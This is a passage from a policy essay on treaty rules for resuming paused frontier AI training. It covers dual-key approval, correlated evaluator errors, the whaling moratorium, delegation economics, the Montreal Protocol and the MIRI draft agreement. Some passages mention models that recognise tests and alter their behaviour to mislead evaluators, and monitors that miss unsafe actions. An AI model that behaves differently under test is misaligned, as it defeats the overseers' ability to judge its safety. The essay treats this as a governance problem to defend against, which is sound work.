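A treaty could instead require a single panel to be stricter, but an equally cautious panel would probably approve fewer safe models than the two bodies would. If the panel's evidence about safe and unsafe models follows two bell curves of equal width, a panel strict enough to approve only 4% of unsafe models would approve about 55% of safe ones, compared with 72% for the two bodies. The two bodies do better because the second adds evidence that the single panel lacks.

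This advantage depends on the two bodies making different mistakes. In the illustration with 400 candidates, 40 unsafe models and 180 safe ones met the floor, and a panel with independent errors reduced the unsafe share of approvals from 18% to about 5%. If the panel instead relies on the floor's test data, and so approves 70% of the unsafe models that met the floor, it approves 28 unsafe models along with the same 153 safe ones. The unsafe share is then about 15%, so the panel adds little protection. It prevents 12 false resumptions instead of 32 but still causes 27 extra false holds.

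Each keyholder may also work less hard because the other is there. If each independently misses 20% of unsafe models, together they miss 4%. If both relax and each misses 45%, together they miss about 20%, the same as one careful body alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument in 2004 about adding guards at nuclear sites. A treaty can reduce this problem by having each body publish its findings under its own name, including the tests it ran, so that people can see after a failure which body missed what.

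### Keeping the two bodies' errors apart

Hiring separate staff for each key doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. People working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and two teams of AI evaluators probably would too.

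The two bodies should therefore differ in their data and methods as well. If both rely on the developer's summary of its tests, an error in the summary misleads both, so each needs the raw logs and its own test tasks. A model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour can also mislead both bodies if they only study how it behaves in tests. One could concentrate on behaviour while the other examined the network's internal workings and records of ordinary use. They should also avoid using the same AI model to read transcripts, since both would then miss whatever that model misses.

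Funding matters because a body that expects to lose money by refusing will tend to approve. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which would pay each body regardless of its decision. Both bodies would still depend on whoever manages the fund, so two funds with different managers would be safer. Separate staffing is harder, because two bodies that recruit from the same few companies may share the same assumptions.

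Negotiators could measure how much the two bodies' errors overlap by having both assess models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe. Suppose each body wrongly approves 20 out of 100. If their errors are independent, both should wrongly approve about 4 of the same models. If they share 14, each approves 70% of the unsafe models that the other missed, which is the overlap in the example above. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, but a large overlap would still be a clear warning.

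### Who should hold the keys

Two technical bodies would answer the same question from different evidence, so the arithmetic above applies most directly to them. But neither has the authority to decide whether a society wants more capable AI, even if it is safe. Governments that want to keep that decision for themselves might not sign.

Experts would usually decide whether the model is safe enough, and governments would decide whether its likely effects, such as job losses, are acceptable. A government's approval then adds little evidence of safety. Suppose the experts approve 8 unsafe models and 153 safe ones, and governments reject half of each group for reasons unrelated to safety. That leaves 4 unsafe models and about 77 safe ones, so the unsafe share is still 5%. False resumptions fall only because there are fewer resumptions. A government may have good grounds for such a refusal, but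 its approval should count as a second safety check only if it has done its own technical work.

Rival states, such as the United States and China, would have strong reasons to look for faults in each other's models, and neither depends on the other's developers for money. Their evidence might therefore be the most independent. But each could also gain by refusing a safe model that would give its rival an advantage. If both have applications pending, they may instead have an incentive to trade approvals, which would let through models that neither state would have approved on their merits. Having each state's technical experts publish their findings before their government votes would make both kinds of abuse more visible, though it wouldn't prevent them.

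### When every keyholder relies on the others

Adding keys can backfire when each holder takes account of what the others probably know. *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, models a jury that convicts only if every juror votes to convict. Each juror has a private clue about whether the defendant is guilty, and a juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote guilty. A juror whose clue suggests innocence may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that if their vote matters, the others' clues must point to guilt. If enough jurors reason this way, a jury that must be unanimous can convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority, and enlarging the jury may make this worse.

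The same reasoning can be applied to resumption by supposing that half of candidate models are unsafe, that each keyholder's private evidence is right 80% of the time, and that all of them think a false resumption is 8 times as bad as a false hold. Each therefore wants to be 89% confident before approving. A keyholder with worrying evidence asks how likely the model is to be safe if everyone else has favourable evidence:

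- With two keys, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the chance is 50%, so the keyholder refuses.
- With three keys, it is 80%, so the keyholder still refuses.
- With four keys, it is 94%, so the keyholder is tempted to approve despite its own evidence.

If every keyholder gave in to this temptation, the others' approvals would stop being informative. In equilibrium, keyholders with worrying evidence therefore approve only some of the time. With four keys and these figures, the predicted approval rates are 0.4% for unsafe models and 44% for safe ones. With twelve keys, they are 0.8% and 36%, so the eight extra keys increase both kinds of mistake. The approval rate for unsafe models is still lower than with two keys, where it is 4%.

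The model applies only if the keyholders want much the same thing, can't share their evidence before they vote, and care about the outcome more than about who gets the blame. Rival states often don't meet the first condition. The political scientist Peter Coughlan showed in 2000 that jurors with similar aims can largely avoid the problem by taking a straw poll first. In an experiment published the same year, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that many people did vote against their own evidence under a unanimity rule. But the groups made fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the model's prediction.

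The problem therefore seems minor with two keys and a high standard of proof, but more serious under a treaty that gives each of a dozen states a veto. The keyholders should record their findings separately, to keep their errors independent, and then exchange evidence before they vote.

### Two AI proposals with two conditions

Draft rules posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023 require both expert and government approval for the largest training runs. They set two thresholds for the size of a run, counting the computation used for any earlier models it builds on. Above the lower threshold, inspectors must oversee the run and may pause it if the model becomes too dangerous for the precautions in place. The rules forbid any run above the higher threshold unless a supermajority of an expert board accepts the developer's safety case and representatives of all participating states also agree.

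Unanimity makes the government part very demanding. If each of 10 states would independently accept a safe run 90% of the time, all of them would accept it only 35% of the time. With 30 states, the figure falls to 4%. The expert board doesn't have this problem because it decides by supermajority, so one eccentric member can't block a run.

A deadlock under the draft need not be permanent, because both limits rise slightly every day on a fixed schedule. The schedule is meant to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. But if the higher limit rose by 0.1% a day, it would double in about 23 months, and a run of twice today's limit would then need neither the board's approval nor the states', though inspectors could still pause it. The board can vote to lower the limits when new discoveries make training more efficient, but unless it does, a blocked developer can wait until the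 limit rises above the size of its run.

The draft has two keys for starting an exceptionally large run but no worked-out test for restarting one that inspectors have paused. It gives the developer "due process" to appeal the pause, but doesn't specify who decides the appeal or what the developer must prove.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting it: scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". The wording, "not lifted before", makes both conditions necessary but leaves open whether meeting them would be enough.

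The two conditions suit different questions. The Future of Life Institute's concerns include economic displacement, loss of freedoms and human extinction. Scientists have no special authority to decide how much unemployment is worth accepting, so it makes sense to ask the public. On safety, however, most people would have to rely on scientists, so their approval would add little independent evidence.

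The Statement also doesn't name a keyholder for either condition. If 75% of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, one government could call that a broad consensus and another could disagree because a quarter dissented. The result would also depend on whether the survey covered people who build AI, people who study its risks, or both. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports polling by the organisers in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. That is good evidence of support for the ban, but it doesn't settle how much support would be enough to lift it. A treaty based on the Statement would have to choose a measure of support, such as votes in national legislatures. Vagueness is acceptable in a public appeal, which has to win signatures from people who disagree about details, but in a treaty it would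 let whoever claimed the right to interpret the two conditions decide whether they had been met.

### The whaling moratorium

The long-running pause on commercial whaling has a scientific key and a political one. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a body of governments that regulates whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* lists among the reasons that scientific uncertainty had made it hard to agree on catch limits and that members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

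The whaling moratorium is in paragraph 10(e) of *The Schedule*, the International Whaling Commission's binding rules. The members undertook to keep the zero limits under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, they would assess the decision's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification" of it. They did not promise to resume whaling if the science was favourable.

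The Commission's Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method of calculating safe catches. Its core is a catch-limit algorithm, which uses surveys and past catches to estimate how large a population is compared with its size before hunting began. It allows no catch at all from a population below 54% of that original size. If *P* is the current population and *D* is its share of the original, the basic catch limit above 54% is

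*c* × (*D* − 0.54) × *P*,

where *c* depends on how fast the population can grow. Whalers could take four times as large a share of a population at 74% of its original size as of an equally productive one at 59%. The less certain the estimates, the lower the limit. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reported in 1993 that the quotas would let populations climb to more than 70% of their original size.

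The whole Scientific Committee, about 100 people, endorsed the procedure. The Commission declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest and told The Independent that the Commission's reasons were political. He pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have committed members to ending the moratorium, since they still had to settle how to inspect whaling fleets and whether whalers could kill whales humanely.

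In its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), the International Whaling Commission accepted the Revised Management Procedure as the main scientific part of a larger scheme, but barred its use until the binding rules contained every part of that scheme, including the missing provisions for inspection and for keeping total catches within the limits. The Commission also agreed to what was in effect a dual-key arrangement, in which the Scientific Committee would have to calculate future catch limits and the Commission would have to approve them. For any population without an approved limit, the catch would be zero.

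The members never completed the scheme. In 2001 they were still arguing about how many international observers to require, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales, and who would pay. In 2004 the chair proposed a package that would have confined commercial whaling to national waters for an initial period, such as five years. Some governments thought its safeguards inadequate, and some objected to any link between the scheme and the end of the moratorium. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have lifted the moratorium. It needed three-quarters of the votes but got 23 in favour and 29 against, with 5 abstentions. By 2006 the working group had confirmed an impasse and could not recommend any further joint work.

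*Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (Goodman, 2017) cites a 1997 resolution in which the Commission also told its scientists not to consider southern minke whales when putting the procedure into practice, unless it advised them to. The resolution was still in effect 20 years later. The Commission, which held the political key, could therefore prevent the scientists from producing a number, as well as reject one they had produced.

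Later votes went in both directions without changing the rules. In the International Whaling Commission's *St. Kitts and Nevis declaration* (2006), members called the moratorium a temporary measure that was "no longer necessary". The non-binding declaration passed by 33 votes to 32 with one abstention (IISD, 2006). In 2018 members adopted the Florianópolis Declaration, which reaffirmed the moratorium, by 40 votes to 27 with 4 abstentions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. At the same meeting, Japan proposed a package that would have let a simple majority change the binding rules, but it did not pass (IISD, 2018). At the autumn 2026 meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that offered a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, before a vote, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial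 whaling* (2026).

### A justified veto or a broken promise

This was arguably a justified veto. When members made the original decision in 1982, they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable and promised only to consider a change. The algorithm calculated how many whales people could safely kill, but not whether whalers would keep to that number. By 1994 the Commission knew that the Soviet Union had substantially under-reported its catches, including of blue, humpback and right whales. False reports could corrupt the algorithm's inputs and hide catches above its limits, so inspection was a reasonable condition.

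Several governments had stated such conditions openly. A British minister said in a parliamentary answer that the government could not contemplate lifting the moratorium without healthy whale stocks, effective enforcement and humane methods of killing (Hansard, 1993). In The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader wrote in reply to Hammond that nobody outside the Scientific Committee had yet established the Committee's simulation results, and asked whether a minority of whaling nations should dominate the Commission.

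The promise was arguably broken because some members kept the moratorium for reasons that no evidence could change. The British answer also described continuing the moratorium as the government's "primary objective". According to a later policy paper, *The International Whaling Commission*, the UK Government opposed all whaling except limited subsistence hunting by indigenous communities. A country with that policy might discuss inspection rules for years, but it would not vote for commercial whaling under any set of rules.

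Goodman argues that the Scientific Committee had never advised that conservation required a moratorium, and that anti-whaling governments had recruited new members to reach the three-quarters majority they needed in 1982. Goodman worked with Japan's delegation and for a Japanese whale research institute, so this is an advocate's account, although the Commission's 2006 declaration makes the same point about the Committee's advice. The claim about recruitment is a useful warning for an AI treaty, because if any state can join and vote on resumption, each side has a reason to bring in allies.

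The veto seems fairly easy to defend in 1994, when the Commission had accepted the number and named relevant gaps in the scheme around it. It seems harder to defend later, because the Commission hadn't defined what would fill those gaps, and members who opposed whaling on principle could keep finding the proposals inadequate. The draft Florianópolis Declaration (International Whaling Commission, 2018) gave the Commission responsibility for restoring populations to their "pre-industrial levels". Regular hunting keeps a population below its unhunted size, so sustained commercial whaling would be incompatible with that aim. The pause had become something close to a permanent ban, although its text still provided for review. A permanent ban may well be the right policy, but members who had accepted a temporary measure could fairly complain that its purpose had changed.

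The moratorium lasted largely because a supermajority rule makes any existing policy hard to change. According to a report by the Parliament of Australia, the zero limits continue automatically each year unless three-quarters of the votes go towards lifting them. The moratorium therefore easily survived a 33 to 32 split among members in 2006. Imposing it had also required three-quarters of the votes, and Goodman counts 28 failed proposals for a moratorium between 1972 and 1982.

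Some countries avoided the dual-key arrangement altogether. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) notes that Norway objected to the moratorium in time and so was never bound by it, and that Iceland left the Commission and rejoined with an objection. Japan withdrew in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. An AI treaty could refuse to allow such objections, but it could not easily stop a powerful state from leaving. If a deadlock drives out a state with frontier developers, those developers may resume training without anyone's approval, which is worse than a compromise that kept some inspection.

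### Ways out of a deadlock

A deadline has little effect unless the rules say what happens when it is missed. The Commission missed its 1990 deadline, and the zero limits continued. Finke's fallback, an extension or an end to the agreement, at least forces a choice, but it favours whichever side prefers to end the agreement. A better rule would give each key its own default. If the safety panel misses its deadline, training should stay paused, because nobody has shown that the model is safe. If the panel has approved but governments then fail to decide within, say, 90 days, the treaty could treat their silence as consent, so that they would have to vote to keep the pause.

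The World Trade Organization has used a strong version of this default since 1995. Its members must adopt a dispute ruling unless they all agree to reject it, whereas under the earlier system the losing country could block it. But from 2017 the United States blocked appointments to the appeal body, and by December 2019 it had too few members to hear new cases. A government that loses its veto over decisions may block appointments instead, so an AI treaty should let panel members stay in office until their successors arrive.

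Requiring reasons for refusal would have helped with whaling if the list of acceptable reasons had been short and fixed. For AI, governments could agree when they sign that a council may refuse a model only because of specified dangers or because its members' legislatures have voted against resuming. If the council refused because of a danger, it would have to state what the developer must do, and the refusal would lapse once the panel confirmed that the developer had done it. A refusal based on legislative votes would need a fresh vote every year. Governments could still object on moral or economic grounds, but they would have to say so openly instead of repeatedly asking for more tests. Nothing can guarantee that the stated reason is the real one, but it will become easier to recognise a state that raises a new objection each time the developer meets the last one.

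A tie-breaker resolves deadlocks by making approval easier. Suppose a third body, as accurate as the other two and independent of them, decides whenever they disagree. The share of safe models approved rises from 72% to 94%, but the share of unsafe models approved also rises, from 4% to 10%. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe candidates, the tie-breaker helps only if a false resumption is less than about 3.4 times as bad as a false hold. At the ratio of 8 used earlier, it does more harm than good. It makes more sense for disputes about procedure, such as whether a refusal rests on a permitted ground.

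Another remedy is to bind the political body before it sees the result. ICCAT (2024), the commission that manages Atlantic tuna and swordfish, drafted such a rule for North Atlantic swordfish. Governments would choose a procedure for calculating catches, and the commission would then have to adopt the three-year catch limit it produces unless its scientists, who check every year, identify exceptional circumstances.

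This would have prevented the whaling deadlock if members had agreed to it, but many would not have. It suits fisheries because managers can lower a catch limit that is too high before much of the stock is gone. A mistaken decision to resume AI training may not be correctable, and the evidence for any AI threshold is far weaker than the evidence behind a fish-stock model. An AI treaty could adopt the restriction on governments by committing them in advance to accept the panel's finding on safety, while leaving them a separate decision on social effects, but it should not make meeting a numerical threshold nearly sufficient for resuming training.

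Partial resumption is probably the most useful remedy, because the keyholders often disagree about only some of a developer's plans. If both accept smaller runs without internet access but one objects to the largest run, the smaller ones can go ahead and may produce evidence about the dispute. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it kept its largest run on hold while other work resumed. The whaling negotiators, by contrast, tried to agree on a whole package, so disputes about costs or scientific whaling could hold up inspection rules that most members might have accepted separately.

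Small steps can still add up to a full resumption that nobody approved. Both bodies should therefore limit the total, for example by capping cumulative computing power, and every permission should expire unless both renew it. They should also agree beforehand on which results would stop the smaller runs. Otherwise, a developer could cite each month without a serious incident as a reason to take the next step, even if the runs were too small to reveal the danger the keyholders had disagreed about.

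## Keeping accountability while adapting to new evidence

Whoever writes a resumption test will get some of it wrong, so somebody needs the power to correct it later. But whoever holds that power might also use it to weaken the test when a developer or a government grows impatient.

A decision is accountable, in the sense used here, if the standard was public before the developer submitted its results, named people made each judgment the standard left open, and someone with access to the evidence can later check whether those people followed the standard. OpenAI's restart in October 2026 falls short because the company had published no pass mark, so nobody can check whether it followed one.

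A test adapts if its outcome changes when the evidence changes. The easiest check is to ask what finding would have reversed the decision. A panel that would have approved a model whatever the tests found isn't adapting, however much discretion it has. Even a fixed floor adapts to evidence about the model, since a model that improves from 3 unsafe actions in 10,000 tasks to 0.5 can go from failing to passing. But it can't adapt to evidence about the floor itself, such as the discovery that a monitor has been missing a quarter of all unsafe actions.

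### How much discretion to give a biased expert

Economists study this trade-off as a delegation problem, in which someone has to leave a decision to a person who knows more but wants something slightly different. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who wants to save but expects to feel tempted to overspend. Before choosing how much to save, the person will learn how badly they need the money now, which nobody else can verify. Fixing the amount in advance would waste that information, but complete freedom would lead to overspending. In a wide range of circumstances, the best rule is to require a minimum amount of saving and let the person choose freely above it. The same reasoning can support a spending cap for a government that values public spending more than its citizens do.

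Suppose a treaty lets an expert panel decide how large a resumed training run may be. The panel's evidence supports some size between 0 and 10 units, with every size equally likely, but the governments can't see that evidence. Under pressure from developers, the panel always prefers 2 units more than the evidence supports. The harm from a wrong choice is the square of the error, so a run that is 2 units too large does 4 units of harm.

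If the panel decides freely, the average harm is 4. If the governments ignore the panel and fix the size at 5, the average harm is 8.3. If they let the panel choose any size up to 8, it is 2.9, the lowest possible with a single limit. When the evidence supports 7 units, for example, the panel wants 9 but can choose only 8. When the evidence supports 3, the panel still chooses 5, but a limit low enough to prevent this would also block many larger runs that the evidence supports. A more biased panel needs a stricter limit. If the panel wanted 4 units more than the evidence supports, the best limit would be 6.

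A simple limit isn't always best. In the savings problem, let θ be how strongly the person's circumstances justify spending now, *f*(θ) how common each level of need is, and β how much weight the person gives to the future when deciding, where 1 means no temptation. A minimum amount of saving is the best rule if, at every level of need too low for the minimum to bind,

θ *f*′(θ) / *f*(θ) ≥ −(2 − β) / (1 − β).

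The left side is roughly the percentage change in how common a level of need is when need rises by 1%. That frequency can fall by up to 6% with mild temptation (β = 0.8) and by up to 3% with strong temptation (β = 0.5). If it falls faster, forbidding a middle range of amounts can work better, because more people will move down to the bottom of the range than up to the top.

Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrected two other results in the original paper. It showed that the best arrangement can include deliberate waste, such as a fee that benefits nobody, even for people with the greatest need.

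*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) adds the option of checking the expert's claim at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The expert chooses freely up to the threshold and can exceed it only after an audit confirms the need.

In the example, suppose an audit reveals exactly what size the evidence supports and costs the equivalent of 1 unit of harm. The governments could lower the limit to 4 units and let the panel request an audit. If the audit shows that the evidence supports more than 6 units, that size would be allowed. The average harm, including the cost of audits, falls from 2.9 to 1.7. Audits remove the error in the largest cases. They also make a tighter limit worthwhile in the others, because the panel can't pass off a weak case as a strong one. The benefit disappears if an audit costs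 4 or more units of harm.

In the 2016 working-paper version of *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared also found that when audits are more expensive, auditing only middling requests may be better. However, this requires the rule-setter to keep promises that look wasteful afterwards, such as allowing more than an audit has justified. If the rule-setter can't be relied on to do so, a threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever any auditing is worthwhile. This matters for treaties because governments are unlikely to keep a promise once it looks plainly wasteful.

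Some trade and fiscal rules already combine numerical limits with exceptions for particular circumstances. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) describe how World Trade Organization members set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap but need to verify their circumstances to exceed it. Halac and Yared mention Germany, whose fiscal rule used to allow extra borrowing during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 the clause has required a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament must approve using the clause and a plan to pay down the extra debt. The newer wording gives the government less room to decide for itself that the clause applies.

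### Whether the assumptions hold for AI training

The least realistic assumption for AI is that an audit reveals the truth. No audit can yet establish whether a frontier model is safe, as METR's October review of Anthropic illustrates. If a panel could waive the floor after an audit that unsafe models sometimes pass, a panel biased towards approval would keep requesting audits, and some unsafe models would get through. Auditors can answer narrower questions much more reliably, such as whether a test environment was misconfigured or whether the developer reported every attempt. An escape clause is therefore reasonable when a developer claims that the test broke, but much less so when it claims that its model is safe despite a bad result.

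Both papers also assume that the direction of the expert's bias is known. Commercial pressure probably pushes a panel towards approval, but members who expect blame for a catastrophe and none for a long delay may lean towards refusal. A limit on what the panel may approve doesn't prevent excessive caution, so a treaty also needs rules about refusals, such as a duty to give reasons for them and a date when they expire.

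To calculate the best limit, governments would need to know how often the evidence supports each size of run. Nobody has these figures, and the limit of 8 in the example depends on assuming that every size up to 10 is equally likely.

The savings rule also directly limits what matters, the amount of money spent, whereas a floor on the unsafe-action rate limits a measurement that developers can game. A cap on the size of the resumed run is closer to the economists' problem because inspectors can verify computing power. The results therefore give some support to letting experts or developers decide freely about small runs and requiring an outside check for large ones, but they offer little help in deciding what that check should be.

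### Waiving a floor and revising it

A waiver lets training resume on one model even though it missed the floor, and the floor stays the same for all other models. A revision changes the floor for all later applications.

Suppose testers replace a monitor that missed 23% of unsafe actions with one that catches them all. A model that used to score 0.8 in 10,000 now scores 1.04 and fails the floor of 1 in 10,000, although its behavior hasn't changed. The governments should decide what they originally meant by the floor rather than grant the developer a waiver, because every other developer with a model near the floor has the same problem. If they meant 1 in 10,000 as the old monitor measured it, the equivalent floor is now 1.3 in 10,000. If they meant the true rate, the floor should stay where it is, and some models that passed earlier should have failed.

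If the reason for an exception would apply to any model, it is a reason to revise the floor. If the problem is a single faulty test, the panel can void the results and order a new test. Repeated waivers for the same reason suggest that the floor is out of date, so a treaty that allows waivers could require a review of the floor after the second such waiver.

A revision can also act as a waiver. If a developer's model scores 1.15 in 10,000 and governments raise the limit to 1.2 a week later, they have changed the rule to suit one applicant. They can reduce the temptation to do this by applying a looser floor only to tests that begin after the revision. A stricter floor can take effect at once, because evidence that the old one was too lax also matters for applications already under review. Governments should also cap the total loosening across revisions, since small changes add up.

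### How the Montreal Protocol changes its numbers

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, governments have repeatedly changed binding limits without renegotiating the treaty. At least every four years, they must reassess the limits using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each reassessment, they convene expert panels to report on the condition of the ozone layer, the effects of damage to it and the available substitutes.

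Only the parties, not the panels, can change the limits, which they do through "adjustments". The treaty's secretariat must circulate any proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that considers it. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

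The original Montreal Protocol would have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, as the evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved, the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. The parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, although the option of voting may have made consensus easier to reach. Finke reports that no party has used the withdrawal clause.

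The Protocol also keeps waivers separate from revisions. After the phase-out, some asthma inhalers still needed CFCs. Governments could apply for an essential-use exemption if the use was necessary for health and no feasible alternative existed. The technology panel assessed the applications, and the parties approved specific quantities for specific years. The phase-out date stayed the same for everyone else, and the exemptions ended as manufacturers developed new inhalers.

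This is a good model of accountable revision, because governments and companies know when the next assessment is due, the experts publish their findings, and the parties must vote openly to depart from them. But the evidence mostly gave the parties reasons to tighten the limits, whereas new evidence about AI might lead governments, under pressure from developers, to loosen a resumption test. Finke also points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. A review every four years would be far too infrequent for AI.

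### How the MIRI draft changes its limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission.

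The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects these figures to change. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computing power training a superintelligence would take, so the limits are deliberately cautious guesses, well below what companies already use for frontier models. Forecasts might improve during the halt, because the relationship between computing power and capability is easier to predict when algorithms and data have stopped improving. The draft agreement also lets its technical body test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to revise the limits.

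Improving algorithms are a strong reason to revise the numerical limits often. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would then achieve what had required 81 times as much computing power at the start. The draft restricts research into better algorithms to slow this trend, but a single discovery could still cause a jump. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed sevenfold on its own.

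| | Montreal Protocol | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | Expert panels that report to all parties | A technical body whose head the Executive Council appoints |
| Schedule | At least every four years | Whenever the technical body proposes a change, plus a review conference every three years |
| Who decides | All parties, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, each with a veto |
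| Urgent changes | No faster route than a proposal with six months' notice | The head of the technical body can act immediately, but only for 30 days |
| If the parties disagree | The current limits continue | The current limits continue, and an urgent change lapses |

The MIRI procedure is faster but is accountable to fewer governments. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that involving fewer parties makes the agreement easier to change. They also think the agreement can withstand short-term pressure to relax the limits, because the Council can amend it only by consensus.

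The vetoes can also prevent the limits from getting stricter. Suppose researchers discover a much more efficient training method, and the head of the technical body lowers the main limit to 10²³ operations. If either country vetoes the change, the limit returns to 10²⁴ after 30 days, even though the method still exists. A safer rule would keep an urgent restriction in force until the Council agreed on a replacement. Scher and colleagues reasonably worry that if one official had that much power, an overzealous one could impose pointless restrictions. The restriction could instead last six months, with an outside panel reviewing the evidence for it.

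The draft also allows exceptions that resemble waivers. The technical body may authorise runs above the limit for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, subject to the Council's veto. It may create a presumption of approval for some runs between the two limits. But the only general test is whether the head of the body deems the activity safe, which is much vaguer than the Protocol's test for essential uses.

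### Whether the MIRI draft has an exit plan

The agreement has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
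- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

The explanation of the draft suggests that world leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power, but the articles on duration and revision don't include them. The draft also gives no indication of what would count as safe for an individual run. If monitoring reveals worrying behaviour, the technical body can pause the run "until it deems it safe" to proceed.

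Critics who would rather keep developing AI slowly under close supervision object that the draft agreement has no exit plan. They also worry that its restrictions on research would slow the safety work that might end the halt. Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body that can change the rules, and that this body can use its judgment once people start producing credible safety cases. They think a more specific plan would be guesswork, and that the people who eventually decide will know more.

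The defenders are probably right about the technical criteria. If governments had written a list in 2020 of what would make AI safe, much of it would look irrelevant today. But governments don't need to know those criteria in advance to agree on who may apply, who has to prove what, how quickly the Council must respond and whether it must publish its reasons. The draft's review conferences would assess whether the agreement is achieving its purposes, but they wouldn't have to consider whether the halt is still necessary. A halt could therefore continue for decades without anyone having to justify it. The whaling moratorium at least included a promise to consider changes by a set date.

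The missing procedure matters more because leaving is so hard. A country that withdraws has to give 12 months' notice and remove its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently inoperable. Other countries may still take action against it, including military action as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These rules make it much harder for an impatient country to end the halt by leaving, but a country with a legitimate complaint also has to rely on the Council.

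### When an agency ignores its own criteria

It can be hard to tell whether officials are responding to evidence or abandoning a commitment, as the case of the West Virginia northern flying squirrel shows. The US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the squirrel as endangered in 1985, when researchers knew of very few living animals. One of the recovery plan's criteria for removing it from the list was that populations should be stable or growing in at least 80% of the designated recovery areas, based on ten years of sampling.

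The Service removed the squirrel from the list in 2008 without showing that the species had met the plan's criteria, which it considered out of date. By then, researchers had captured more than 1,000 squirrels at over 100 sites. The animals are nocturnal and difficult to trap, so estimates of population trends were unreliable. The Service relied partly on evidence that squirrels had persisted at the same sites over several generations.

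A conservation group sued, and the district court ruled in its favour, finding that the Service had in effect revised the recovery plan without the public comment that the Endangered Species Act requires. In *Friends of Blackwater v. Salazar* (2012), an appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one, holding that the plan was guidance and did not bind the Service. The Act itself lists five factors that determine whether a species is endangered, including threats to its habitat, and requires the Service to use the best available data. If the plan had been binding, the Service might have had to keep a recovered species on the list because the old plan called for a kind of survey that didn't suit that species.

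The group's complaint was still reasonable. The Act requires recovery plans to contain "objective, measurable criteria" wherever practicable, and these achieve little if the agency can disregard them. An agency under pressure from loggers or developers would also have a motive to declare inconvenient criteria out of date and replace them with ones the species already met. It is hard to tell this from an honest correction by looking only at the result.

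The Service did publish its proposal to remove the squirrel from the list, invite comments and give reasons, so people could identify who had made the decision and challenge it in court. But they had no chance to debate the new measure before knowing what result it would produce. The Service could have avoided much of this problem by revising the criteria before applying them. That would have taken longer, and the squirrel would probably have come off the list anyway.

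The extra step matters more for AI training because a mistaken decision to resume may be impossible to reverse. If the Service is wrong about a squirrel, its monitoring may reveal a decline in time to restore protection. A treaty should therefore state that its criteria are binding until governments revise them, and that nobody may change a criterion and apply the new version in the same decision.

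### Five designs on four difficult cases

The following comparison uses five versions of the running example:

- Under the floor alone, training resumes if the unsafe-action rate is below 1 in 10,000.
- Under the panel alone, the experts may consider the rate but can decide either way without giving reasons.
- Under a hard floor followed by a panel, a model has to meet the floor and get the panel's approval, but the panel needn't explain a refusal and nobody can revise the floor.
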